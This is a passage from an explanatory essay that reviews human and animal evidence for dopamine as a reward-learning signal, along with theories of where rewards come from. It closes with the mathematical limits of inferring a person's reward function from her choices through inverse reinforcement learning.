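If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a randomly chosen person with raised dopamine scores higher than a randomly chosen person on placebo is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the effect and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the overall effect of 0.18, that chance is 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the drug did nothing. It is 57 per cent for reward learning and 59 per cent for vigour. The difference between drug and placebo accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in overall reward scores.

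Even these small effects may be overestimates. Mkrtchian and colleagues tested whether small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, and found signs of publication bias in the overall reward result. They found no significant signs of it for reward learning or discounting, and there were too few studies of vigour to run the test. Many of the original studies also had a high risk of bias in how they assigned people to drug or placebo.

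The results for learning and discounting depend on how the analysts classified low doses. Dopamine neurons have receptors that reduce dopamine release when activated. A low dose of a drug that blocks dopamine receptors may mainly block these ones, which would raise dopamine, and a low dose of a drug that imitates dopamine may do the opposite. Mkrtchian and colleagues therefore reversed the usual classification for some low-dose studies. When they classified every drug by its usual action, the effects on reward learning and discounting became negligible, and the conclusion about reward overall changed too. The reversal has a sound rationale, but the main human drug evidence for dopamine's role in reward learning depends on it.

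The effect on vigour did not depend on that judgement, but it is weaker support for step 1, the claim that reward signals train choices, because someone can press a button faster for a large prize without having learned anything. The effect may also not come from dopamine bursts. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, found that fast changes in striatal dopamine were neither necessary nor sufficient to set how vigorously mice moved their forelimbs. A pill changes dopamine for hours, so its effect on vigour could come from the slowly changing background level.

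Few of the pooled studies separated learning from sensitivity to reward. A volunteer who picks the better option more often after taking a drug may have a higher learning rate, meaning she corrects her estimates faster. She may also care more about the reward or follow her estimates more strictly, and as with the two cafés, choices alone can't distinguish these two. So an observer can't tell which part of the model a drug changed from its effect on choice alone.

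The discounting results are similarly ambiguous. Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest that dopamine makes a reward's benefits seem larger, while serotonin may make the costs of getting it seem smaller or raise the discount factor. All the serotonin studies of discounting asked people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, and any of these changes would make someone more willing to wait.

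Serotonin also matters to the four-step argument because it is linked to punishment. If serotonin does part of the training, a reward function based only on what triggers dopamine neurons would omit some of what people learn to avoid. But the evidence for this is not strong. Most of the serotonin studies lowered serotonin by depriving people of tryptophan, the amino acid the body makes it from, and researchers dispute how much effect this has. The overall effect on punishment became clear only after Mkrtchian and colleagues removed outlying studies. In the few studies that separated learning from sensitivity, raising serotonin made people learn faster from punishment but made them less sensitive to it.

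### Patients with too little dopamine

Parkinson's disease kills the midbrain neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum, and levodopa makes up for part of the loss. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, Meder, Sterf and colleagues (2026) had 68 patients search for points on an eight-by-eight grid of tiles. The researchers randomly assigned half to play after taking their regular dose and half to play just before the next dose, about four hours after the last one. Clicking a tile revealed a reward of up to 50 points. Neighbouring tiles tended to have similar rewards, so finding a high reward was a reason to try the tiles next to it. Players had 25 clicks per round and could click the same tile repeatedly. Earlier results stayed on the screen, so players didn't need to remember them.

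The 35 controls were of similar age and also had an illness, polyneuropathy, which damages nerves outside the brain and spinal cord but usually leaves the dopamine system intact.

Patients on levodopa earned far more than patients off it, with an effect size of 1.4. This means that a randomly chosen patient on the drug would earn more than a randomly chosen patient off it about 84 per cent of the time. Controls earned more than the medicated patients, with an effect size of 0.6. Patients off medication made only 3 per cent of their clicks on tiles they had already tried, compared with 16 per cent for patients on medication and 26 per cent for controls. For patients off medication, the size of the last reward also made little difference to how far they moved for their next click.

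Meder and colleagues then asked what kind of exploration this was. In their model, a player adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward she expects from each tile:

$$U(x) = m(x) + b\,u(x)$$

$m(x)$ is the expected reward, $u(x)$ is how uncertain she is about it, and $b$ is how strongly uncertainty attracts her. She chooses among the tiles by a softmax rule. Suppose she knows that one tile is worth 40, and expects 30 from an untried tile with an uncertainty of 10. The untried tile scores 35 if $b$ is 0.5, so she will usually stay with the known one, but it scores 45 if $b$ is 1.5, so she will usually try it.

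Patients off medication had a higher $b$ than either of the other groups, but their choices were no more random on average (randomness is the inverse of the rationality parameter). They also generalised less than the controls from one tile to its neighbours. An observer who used the plain softmax rule, with no bonus for uncertainty, might wrongly conclude that these patients were careless or had little interest in points.

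The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the study had no placebo and compared different patients rather than the same patients on and off levodopa. Parkinson's disease also affects the hands, so slips of the mouse could explain why the unmedicated patients repeated fewer clicks and clicked more often on an adjacent tile. Meder and colleagues suggest that future studies record erroneous clicks.

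A lack of dopamine does not always make people explore more. Ianni, Eisenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, mention two studies in which Parkinson's patients off medication stayed too long with a dwindling source of reward, compared with controls. Medication partly corrected this. These results may be the opposite of those from the grid task because leaving the source required travelling time, whereas trying a new tile required only a click.

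One likely reason the effect on the grid was so much larger than in healthy volunteers is that the patients had lost much of their dopamine, and levodopa brought them back towards a normal level. Healthy people already have a level that works. Some evidence suggests that performance falls when dopamine is either too low or too high. If so, the same pill could help one healthy volunteer and hinder another, making the average effect small.

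But patients don't always show larger effects. Mkrtchian and colleagues note that the effects they found in volunteers are similar in size to those an earlier meta-analysis found for dopamine in Parkinson's disease. Meder and colleagues acknowledge that levodopa helped their patients much more than it had in earlier studies, and suspect that tasks with a hidden structure are especially hard for people with too little dopamine. If so, the figure of 1.4 is specific to one demanding task and shouldn't be used as a general measure of dopamine's influence.

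The same dose of levodopa can also have opposite effects in different parts of a patient's brain. According to the 2023 study *Aberrations in temporal dynamics of cognitive processing induced by Parkinson's disease*, Parkinson's depletes dopamine more in the upper striatum than in the lower striatum. Enough levodopa to restore the upper part may therefore overload the lower part, which is involved in predicting rewards. A patient could get better at one task and worse at another.

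### Scanning dopamine release

Drug studies show the effects of changing dopamine, but not when people normally release it. Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure release without surgery. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer, usually raclopride, which attaches to D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so when a person releases more of it, less tracer stays attached and the scanner detects the drop.

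In *Dopamine release in human associative striatum during reversal learning*, Grill, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2024) used this method with 26 people who played a guessing game. On each trial, the player guessed whether a hidden number was above or below five, and won three Swedish kronor if the guess was right. For the first half-hour, "above" was right 80 per cent of the time. Then, without warning, "below" became the better guess, and after that the better guess switched every five minutes.

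Every player released dopamine around the first reversal, mainly in the caudate, an upper part of the striatum. Players who released more tended to switch to the new rule sooner. The results were inconclusive for the nucleus accumbens, where many of the animal experiments measured dopamine. The data were only about one and a half times as probable if dopamine had changed there as if it hadn't.

The standard account predicts dips in dopamine just after a reversal, because the player keeps making a guess that used to win and now mostly loses, so her prediction errors are mostly negative. PET showed a rise instead. Grill and colleagues think that dopamine in this region may respond to surprise, whether good or bad. But PET can't rule out a mixture of dips and bursts, because each two-minute image covered about ten 12-second trials. The average player needed only about six trials to give up the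 old guess, so one image could include both losses on the old guess and unexpected wins on the new one.

PET images are also blurry. The scanner used in the 2024 study *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* could distinguish details of 2.5 to 3 millimetres, and a piece of striatum that size contains a great many cells. The study scanned people for 75 minutes while they were fasting and again after a milkshake. Their dopamine responses varied widely and had no significant relation to body fat. A milkshake is closer to an everyday reward than points on a grid, but this kind of scan gives one overall comparison and can't track the response from sip to sip.

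Other tracers measure how much dopamine a person can make and how many receptors are available, which are fairly stable traits. Ianni and colleagues used them with 57 healthy adults, who played a game of picking apples from trees that gradually ran out. The best strategy is to leave a tree when its yield falls below the average for the orchard, so players should leave sooner when the next tree is close. People with more available D1 and D2/3 receptors in parts of the striatum adjusted more to differences between orchards. The scans took place months before or after the game, so the result concerns lasting differences between people. It doesn't establish that the receptors caused the differences in play.

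### Electrodes during brain surgery

Fast measurements in the human brain have come from patients who already needed surgery. Surgeons often keep patients awake while implanting electrodes to treat movement disorders, and some patients agree to play a game during the operation. *A computational approach to "free will" constrained by the games we play*, a 2012 review, describes how a team recorded neurons firing in the substantia nigra while Parkinson's patients gambled. Firing doesn't directly show how much dopamine reaches other parts of the brain. To estimate that, researchers repeatedly vary the voltage of a carbon fibre in the brain. Dopamine that touches the fibre reacts and changes the current, and a statistical model converts the current into a concentration.

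Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues (2011), in *Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum*, first showed that sub-second dopamine detection could work in a person, with one patient. In 2016 the same group reported results from an investment game. The dopamine signal combined the ordinary prediction error with what the player could have won or lost by betting differently, according to *Next generation brain sensing*, the website of NebulaNeuro, a company that members of the group later founded. Someone who bets a small amount before the market rises makes a profit but misses a larger one. If the signal reflects both, nobody can work out from the signal alone how rewarding the profit was.

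These recordings also show dopamine responding to things other than reward. In *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* (Bang, Kishida and colleagues, 2020), patients judged the direction of moving dots. Dopamine and serotonin both tracked how long decisions took in the one patient with an electrode in the putamen, another part of the striatum. *Sub-second and multi-second dopamine dynamics underlie variability in human time perception* (2024) found that fast dopamine signals accompanied underestimates of how much time had passed. *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context and value* (Batten, Bang and colleagues, 2024) found that both chemicals tracked social context as well as value while patients exchanged money.

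Surgical recordings are fast enough to distinguish a response to a cue from a response to the reward a second later, which PET can't do. But they cover only one tiny spot in the brain for the length of an operation, and the samples are very small. Bang and colleagues had four patients with electrodes in the caudate and one with an electrode in the putamen. The patients' illnesses matter too. According to NebulaNeuro's summary of a 2025 study, unexpected offers of money produced opposite patterns of dopamine and serotonin release in patients with essential tremor, but not in patients with Parkinson's disease. Recordings from Parkinson's patients may therefore be a poor guide to healthy brains, particularly when researchers are measuring dopamine.

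### A signal in the nose

In October 2026, Sands and colleagues reported the shift from reward to cue in healthy people, using recordings from the olfactory epithelium, the tissue high in the nose that detects smells. The volunteers did one task for sips of liquid and another for money. The shift appeared in both, which suggests that the signal isn't specific to taste or smell. In the money task, the signal adjusted quickly when the researchers changed the size or timing of the reward without warning, as temporal-difference learning predicts.

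However, even when an electrode in the nose is close to the brain, it doesn't directly measure the striatum. In *Theta oscillations are an organizational unit of odor processing*, a 2026 study of electrical activity in six healthy volunteers, the electrode lay about a millimetre from the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive smell signals. In the standard account, dopamine can train a choice only by changing connections in circuits that select actions, and the lining of the nose doesn't select actions. The signals in the nose and the striatum might have a common source, or the nose might receive a copy of a prediction that the brain computes elsewhere. Researchers could test how closely the signals match by recording from both places at the same time, perhaps in patients already having surgery.

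Five of the study's authors, including the senior author, Read Montague, also have a commercial interest as founders of NebulaNeuro. The company has three patents pending on its method of extracting chemical signals and lists the nasal electrode as one use of its products. This interest is a good reason to want another laboratory to replicate the study.

### From laboratory games to ordinary choices

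The drug studies changed dopamine and found small average changes in people's choices. The recording studies found signals in people that look like prediction errors, but didn't alter those signals. Together, these results make it plausible that dopamine bursts train choices in people as they do in animals, but they don't show that a particular burst changed what a person did next.

We also can't infer from the small drug effects how much of human choice depends on dopamine. People on placebo have working dopamine systems, so the studies compare a normal amount of dopamine with somewhat more or less. Parkinson's disease removes much more dopamine, but it also impairs movement and planning, so studying patients can't isolate the effect of losing a training signal.

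The games differ from most of life. In Grill and colleagues' card game, players could rely only on which guesses had recently won. The woman choosing between two cafés knows their prices, has heard what her friends think and may be late for work. She has also had years to form habits, and dopamine may have helped to form them in ways that an hour-long experiment would miss. Dopamine could therefore explain more or less of people's choices outside the laboratory. She makes some choices, such as which career to enter, only once or twice, which leaves little trial and error for a training signal to work on.

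Testing whether dopamine responses shape everyday choices would take measurements over many ordinary days. Researchers would need to check whether a larger response to a person's coffee on Monday made her more likely to return for another on Tuesday, after accounting for what she knew and how much she said she had liked it. They would then need to alter the response and see whether her choices changed. PET keeps people in a scanner for more than an hour, and surgical recordings end with the operation. A nasal sensor might eventually be practical outside the laboratory, if its signal matches the one in the striatum.

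## What the brain treats as rewarding

In the dopamine experiments, the reward was a drop of juice or a few kronor, and the researchers decided how much to give. Outside the laboratory, a person's brain has to work out for itself how rewarding something is, for example by judging how good an apple was from its taste, smell and texture. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?*. Step 2 of the argument, that a reward function can describe what triggers the brain's reward signals, depends on how the brain solves this problem.

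### Relief from a bodily need

One old answer is that things are rewarding when they meet a need of the body. Clark Hull's version of this idea dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a formula for reward. They describe the body by a set of levels, such as glucose, water and temperature. Each level $h_i$ has a set point $h_i^*$, which is its ideal value. The drive is the distance of the whole body from its set points:

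$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ set how steeply the drive grows as the levels move away from their set points. If an outcome changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

In a simplified case, water is the only need, its set point is 10, and the drive is the squared distance of the water level from 10. A drink raises the level by 2.

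| Water level before | Drive before | Water level after | Drive after | Reward from the drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose an observer watches a woman accept or refuse this drink but can't see her water level, which is 6, 9 or 10 equally often. If refusing is worth 0 and the rationality parameter is 1, the softmax rule implies that she accepts almost always at 6, half the time at 9 and 2 per cent of the time at 10, or 51 per cent of the time overall. An observer who assumes that the drink has one fixed reward will conclude that it is worth about 0.02 to her, so that she hardly cares whether she gets it. That is roughly right at 9 and badly wrong at 6. Watching her for longer would only make him more confident in this estimate, unless he also recorded something related to her thirst, such as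 the time since her last drink. If he had watched her only after exercise, he would think that she loved the drink, and a machine built on his estimate would keep giving it to her after she had had enough.

A second need can make meeting the first less rewarding. Suppose the drive is ordinary straight-line distance ($m = n = 2$) and a drink makes up a water deficit of 3. For someone who isn't hungry, the drive falls from 3 to 0, so the drink is worth 3. If she also has a food deficit of 4, the drive falls only from 5 to 4, so the same drink is worth 1. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Under the squared distance in the table, the needs would add up independently, and hunger would not change the drink's value.

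Their formula avoids a circular definition that has long bothered learning theorists, who say that animals seek reward and then define reward as whatever animals seek. Physiologists can measure how far an animal's body is from its normal state without observing its choices. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, for an animal that discounts the future, the policy that yields the most reward is the one that keeps the body closest to its set points over time, with later deviations counting for less. Without discounting, rises and falls in drive cancel out, so total reward depends only on the first and last states, and a nearly fatal deviation in between does not reduce it.

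This proof shows a difficulty in inferring reward from behaviour. An animal rewarded for reducing its needs and an animal penalised for having them would follow the same best policy, so an observer could not tell from their choices which kind of signal the brain uses.

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, just before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, their temperature fell less and less after the injection. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns the same response because warming up after the cue reduces its total deviation from normal temperature over the next 24 hours.

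Timing is another difficulty, because dopamine neurons respond to food at once, well before digestion changes anything in the blood. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. The experimenters then added a new key that delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. The first group pecked the new key until they were no longer thirsty, while the second group ignored it. Yet when other groups received water by both routes in different proportions, they all stopped after about the same total amount. The animals found pecking rewarding because they felt water in the mouth, but they stopped because of how much water had entered the body by either route.

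If reward depends on an estimate, the reward will be wrong whenever the estimate is. Hungry animals work for saccharin, which has no calories, and on this account they do so because their brains mistake sweetness for energy. People also eat rich food when they aren't hungry. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant $T$ to the reward from very palatable food. With a $T$ of 5 in the table, a drink at a level of 10 would be worth 1 instead of −4, and the woman would take it although she needs nothing. The next one would be worth −7, so she would stop a little above her set point. They base the extra term on evidence that opioid signals in the brain can override fullness. But such a constant could explain the appeal of almost anything an animal consumes without needing it, so the theory's value depends on how well $T$ can be measured independently.

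There is good evidence that bodily needs affect the dopamine system. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which signal stored energy, inhibit them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same formula to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on both the animal's need for sodium and the taste. The theory works well for food, water and salt, but it is harder to apply to the many things people want that have no obvious level in the blood.

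### Many drives, and different ones at different ages

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how neuroscience could help to make AI safe, lists food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition among the primary rewards. Drinking water soon stops being rewarding, but eating never quite does, perhaps because the body can store food as fat but can't store much water. Researchers know the food pathways fairly well, partly because they are targets for obesity treatments, but they understand little about the circuits for affection or parental care. Much of any reward function that includes what people want from one another is therefore still unknown.

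The brain has many drives and needs some way to choose between them. Economists and many neuroscientists think that it converts everything to a common currency. In support of this, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, respond to the value of a drink on offer whatever its flavour. Juechems and Summerfield think instead that the brain keeps a separate scale for each need and acts on whichever need is greatest at the time.

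Priorities can change quickly. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) trained thirsty male zebra finches to fetch water when a coloured light came on. Males that were alone and silent fetched it 78 per cent of the time. They went for the water less often when a female was present, and least often while singing to her. Their dopamine response to the light also shrank. The female's calls during a male's song produced bursts of dopamine in the part of his striatum devoted to singing, but recordings of calls did not.

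The male was still thirsty, and the water would have done his body just as much good. The formula can explain this if courtship counts as a competing need, like the hunger that lowered the drink's value from 3 to 1. But that need would have to appear when a female enters the cage, without any level in the male's body dropping first. A theorist can always add a courtship variable, but would have to infer it from the bird's behaviour, which brings back the circular definition that Keramati and Gutkin set out to avoid.

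Mineault and colleagues also point out that rewards change over a lifetime, so even one person can't be assumed to have a single, fixed reward function. A reward function can account for thirst if the state includes the body's water level, but between the ages of 10 and 20 the function itself seems to change, unless the state also includes age or hormone levels. An observer who pooled ten years of a person's choices would in effect be averaging several reward functions.

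### How money and songs become rewarding

Temporal-difference learning can explain why people want money even though it meets no bodily need, which older theories of drive could not explain. In the worked example, the light gained value because it predicted juice. Money could gain value in the same way, because it predicts food, warmth and other things it buys. On this account, money appears in the value function but is not a reward in the strict sense, because the reward function still contains only the food and the warmth.

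Someone who wants money only for what it buys should lose interest in banknotes once she learns that shops have stopped accepting them. If money has become a reward in its own right, she might keep collecting them. An observer who has only seen her in ordinary shops can't tell which is true. Mineault and colleagues treat the origin of learned rewards as an open question. They mention a speculation that the brain handles money through the same pathways as food, because the appetite for both is slow to saturate.

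Birdsong gives better evidence that a brain can build a new reward. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male tutor, usually by the age of 35 days. He then practises until he is about 90 days old, with no food reward for singing a note correctly. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons signal how well a bird sings. They recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 birds. As each bird sang, they played a 50-millisecond burst of sound over one syllable, a little less than half the time, so that the bird heard himself make a mistake.

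Seventeen of the neurons responded to these mistakes. Their firing dropped by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by 77 per cent when the syllable came out clean. In birds with two target syllables, the rise was 67 per cent for a syllable that the researchers distorted half the time and 22 per cent for one they distorted a fifth of the time. A prediction error should behave this way, because a clean syllable exceeds the bird's expectations by more when distortion is more likely. When the bird was only listening, the neurons responded no differently to clean and distorted recordings. So a sound was good or bad only in relation to the note the bird was supposed to be singing at that moment.

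Those birds already knew their songs. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in six young males while they were learning theirs. The researchers compared each attempt at a syllable with the previous 11. In 24 of 25 syllables, dopamine rose after attempts that were closer to the adult version than recent ones had been, and in all 25 it fell after attempts that were further away. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song tended to change in ways that had been followed by more dopamine.

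The adult version in this comparison was the song that each bird ended up singing, not the tutor's, so the comparison does not show that dopamine rises as the song gets closer to the tutor's. If dopamine steers the song, the bird will end up near whatever had produced dopamine, whether or not this resembles what the tutor sang. Kasdin and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that, while a bird was learning an element of the tutor's syllable, attempts that included the element came with more dopamine. They did not alter dopamine themselves, but *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, a thesis from Duke University, found that young birds need dopamine signalling in this part of the striatum to learn their song. Adults need it too, since their song slowly deteriorated when Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, suppressed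 dopamine at the start of song sequences.

The bird's brain may make this comparison in a cortex-like area that receives input from hearing regions and connects to the dopamine neurons. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found that cells there responded to disruptive sounds while the bird sang but not while he was silent, and that birds with damage to the area learned badly. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, modelled how such a circuit could learn to detect mistakes. Their simulated circuit receives the tutor's song together with timing signals from the brain's song-producing area, and it learns to cancel the song out. When the bird later sings, correct notes produce almost no response in the circuit, so the larger response to a wrong note can serve as an error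 signal. A simple program that learned from this signal copied a real song, which shows that the mechanism could work, but nobody yet knows whether finches use it.

A finch learns the standard it practises towards, but inborn wiring helps to select that standard. Young finches copy a live tutor's song but fail to copy the same kind of song from a loudspeaker. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation*, a review, describes an experiment that suggests why. A live tutor's song caused neurons from the periaqueductal gray, a part of the midbrain, to release dopamine in a song area, but song from a loudspeaker did not. When the experimenters stimulated this pathway while the loudspeaker played, the young birds learned from the loudspeaker. The pathway that later carries dopamine to the singing part of the striatum is also in place early. In *Songbird mesostriatal dopamine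 pathways are spatially segregated*, Ramarao, Jones and colleagues (2023) found it in birds 30 to 35 days old, before they had practised much.

### Inborn drives or goals people set themselves

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks everything people want goes back to inborn circuits. In the blog posts that Mineault and colleagues summarise, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex and parts of the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. By his rough estimate it makes up 96 per cent of the brain, and it learns from scratch within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains what he calls "relatively simple, genetically hardcoded circuits", which send rewards and other training signals to the rest of the brain. An adult's ambitions may be too complicated to trace directly, so he would study the inborn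 drives and how the learning subsystem builds on them. He is most interested in the drives behind social and moral instincts, because he wants engineers to build edited versions of them into advanced AI.

Juechems and Summerfield start from the same drive-reduction formula as Keramati and Gutkin but extend it to goals people set for themselves. They suggest that people acquire set points for things like financial security, professional status and moral worth, and that reward is progress towards them. In their example, a school student is choosing a career. Standard reinforcement learning would require her to search an enormous number of possible futures for the most rewarding one. In their account, she decides to become a lawyer, and studying for her exams is then rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal.

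A 1997 study reported that New York cab drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. This looks like a set point for a day's income, but other economists have since disputed the finding, and drivers might also go home early on busy days because those days are tiring.

In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and were paid according to how many animals they had of the scarcer species. Players attended about as much to the imbalance in their zoo as to the number of animals on offer. However, the payment rule made balance profitable, so someone who cared only about money would have behaved in much the same way. The brain scans are more informative. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, tracked how far a choice evened up the two species, regardless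 of the total number of animals and therefore of the payout. This is consistent with the brain measuring progress towards a goal, although the experimenters set that goal.

This account is weakest at explaining where goals come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, a person can't have chosen the goal for its reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals serve simpler needs and that others come from friends or advertising. They admit that they don't know how people compute goals, but they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. They also accept that liking alone explains some choices, such as taking an extra bite of dessert on a full stomach.

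Byrnes could agree with much of this. He would expect a chain of means that ends in hunger, and advice from friends could work through an inborn drive for approval. The disagreement is over whether a goal can keep motivating someone when no inborn drive supports it. Experimenters could give people an arbitrary target, with no payment, no audience and nothing new to discover, and then measure whether progress towards it still produced prediction errors after several weeks. If it did, that would be evidence for self-set goals. But a defender of inborn drives could always propose another one, such as a liking for finished tasks, so they would need to commit to a list of drives beforehand and say which circuits are responsible.

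Researchers could test this more directly in finches by letting a young bird memorise his tutor's song, then silencing the midbrain pathway that responded to the tutor's company. If the bird's dopamine signals still tracked how closely his practice matched the song, the learned standard would no longer depend on the inborn circuit that had helped him learn it. Existing evidence complicates a strict division between a part of the brain that supplies rewards and a part that learns, since the finch's error signal seems to come from a learned comparison in a cortex-like area before it reaches the dopamine neurons.

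If Byrnes is right, everyone may have a broadly similar and fairly compact reward function. Its inputs would be things like hormone levels and the brain's guess that somebody approves of the person, and would not include coffee. To get from that function to a particular woman's choice of café, an observer would also need to know what she had learned over her life. Byrnes also objects to using inverse reinforcement learning to recover the reward function.

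On the goal-based account, a student's reward function changes whenever she takes up or drops a goal. A function inferred from her last year at school, when she wanted to be a lawyer, would give a high score to anything that helped her become one. If she then decided to teach instead, a machine still using that function would keep sending out her law school applications. An analyst could keep the function fixed by adding her current goals to the state, but to predict what she will do next year, he would need a rule, which nobody has, for how she acquires new goals.

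## Working back from choices to a reward function

An observer can't completely recover a person's reward function from her choices, even if the function is fixed and he can see everything it depends on. This holds even if he also knows her rationality parameter, $\beta$, which sets how strictly her choices follow value. The problem is harder in practice because people's needs change from hour to hour and their goals from year to year.

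The observer starts with demonstrations of what the woman he is watching does in each situation. He also needs a model of the world, which gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if he watches for long enough, he can work out both her policy and these probabilities by counting. For example, if she reaches a corner 200 times and walks on 158 times, he estimates that she walks on 79 per cent of the time. He usually has to assume her discount factor and the rule that turns values into choices.

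The result is a set of reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well. Some methods use a tie-breaking rule to pick one, and others give each function a probability.

### A chooser who never slips

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with someone who always takes the best action. In their simplest setting, reward depends only on the state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, and let $a_1$ stand for whichever action she takes in each state. The matrix $P_{a_1}$ holds the probabilities of moving between states when she takes that action, and $P_a$ holds the probabilities for some other action. If she keeps to her policy, the value of each state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next:

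$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for her policy to be optimal. Every action available in a state brings the same immediate reward, so hers is best if it leads to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. For every other action $a$, this means

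$$P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V$$

The inequality must hold in every state, and the formula for $V$ above turns it into a condition on $R$. If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides are zero, so the condition holds whatever she does. It also holds if the reward is 7 everywhere, because then no state is better than any other.

Even without such degenerate solutions, the condition barely constrains how much she wants something. Suppose a cat can spend each hour on the sofa or the windowsill, and always goes to the sofa. Wherever the cat is now, it will be on the sofa next hour, so the two places differ in value only by this hour's reward. The condition then reduces to $R(\text{sofa}) \geq R(\text{sill})$. However long someone watches the cat, its choices won't show whether it loves the sofa or barely prefers it.

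Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breakers, as The Gradient explains. They looked for the reward function under which the observed action beats the next best one by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of any reward and a penalty for large rewards. With a cap of 1 and a small penalty, the sofa gets 1 and the windowsill gets −1. If the cap is raised to 10, the rewards are 10 and −10. If the penalty is large enough, both are zero. The cat behaves the same way in all these cases, so the differences come entirely from the analyst's settings.

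In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem for programs that copy an expert. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. If a program accumulates the same discounted total of each feature as the expert, it earns the same total reward whatever the weights are.

If the cat spent even one afternoon on the windowsill, an observer who assumed it always chose optimally would have to conclude that it values both places equally.

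### Tea and coffee

The softmax rule allows for lapses and uses them as evidence. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. Dividing one softmax probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{coffee})} = \beta\,[Q(\text{tea}) - Q(\text{coffee})]$$

The left side is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. The rationality parameter times the gap in value is therefore 1, and many combinations satisfy this.

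| $\beta$ | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Tea chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 73% |
| 1 | −4 | −5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 73% |

The first three rows differ only by a constant added to both drinks' values, which cancels out. She may love both drinks or dislike both. The observer would need to offer her a third option, such as no drink, to see how they compare with it. In the last row, she cares ten times as much about the difference but follows her values a tenth as strictly.

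Assuming that $\beta$ is known removes the ambiguity of scale, but only by choosing a unit. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this openly, measuring rewards in units of the randomness in the expert's choices. A gap of 1 then means "enough to produce a 73 per cent preference". (What happens when $\beta$ is unknown is a harder problem.)

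An imperfect chooser can reveal more than a perfect one. If this person always picked tea, the observer would know only that she preferred it, as with the cat. How often she picks coffee instead shows how strong the preference is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that softmax behaviour narrows down the reward function further than optimal behaviour does. They also warn that comparisons reveal the strength of a preference only if the randomness has the assumed form. Under the softmax rule, a 99.9 per cent preference is about seven times as strong as a 73 per cent preference. If the hidden influences on her choice follow a bell curve instead, the ratio is about five.

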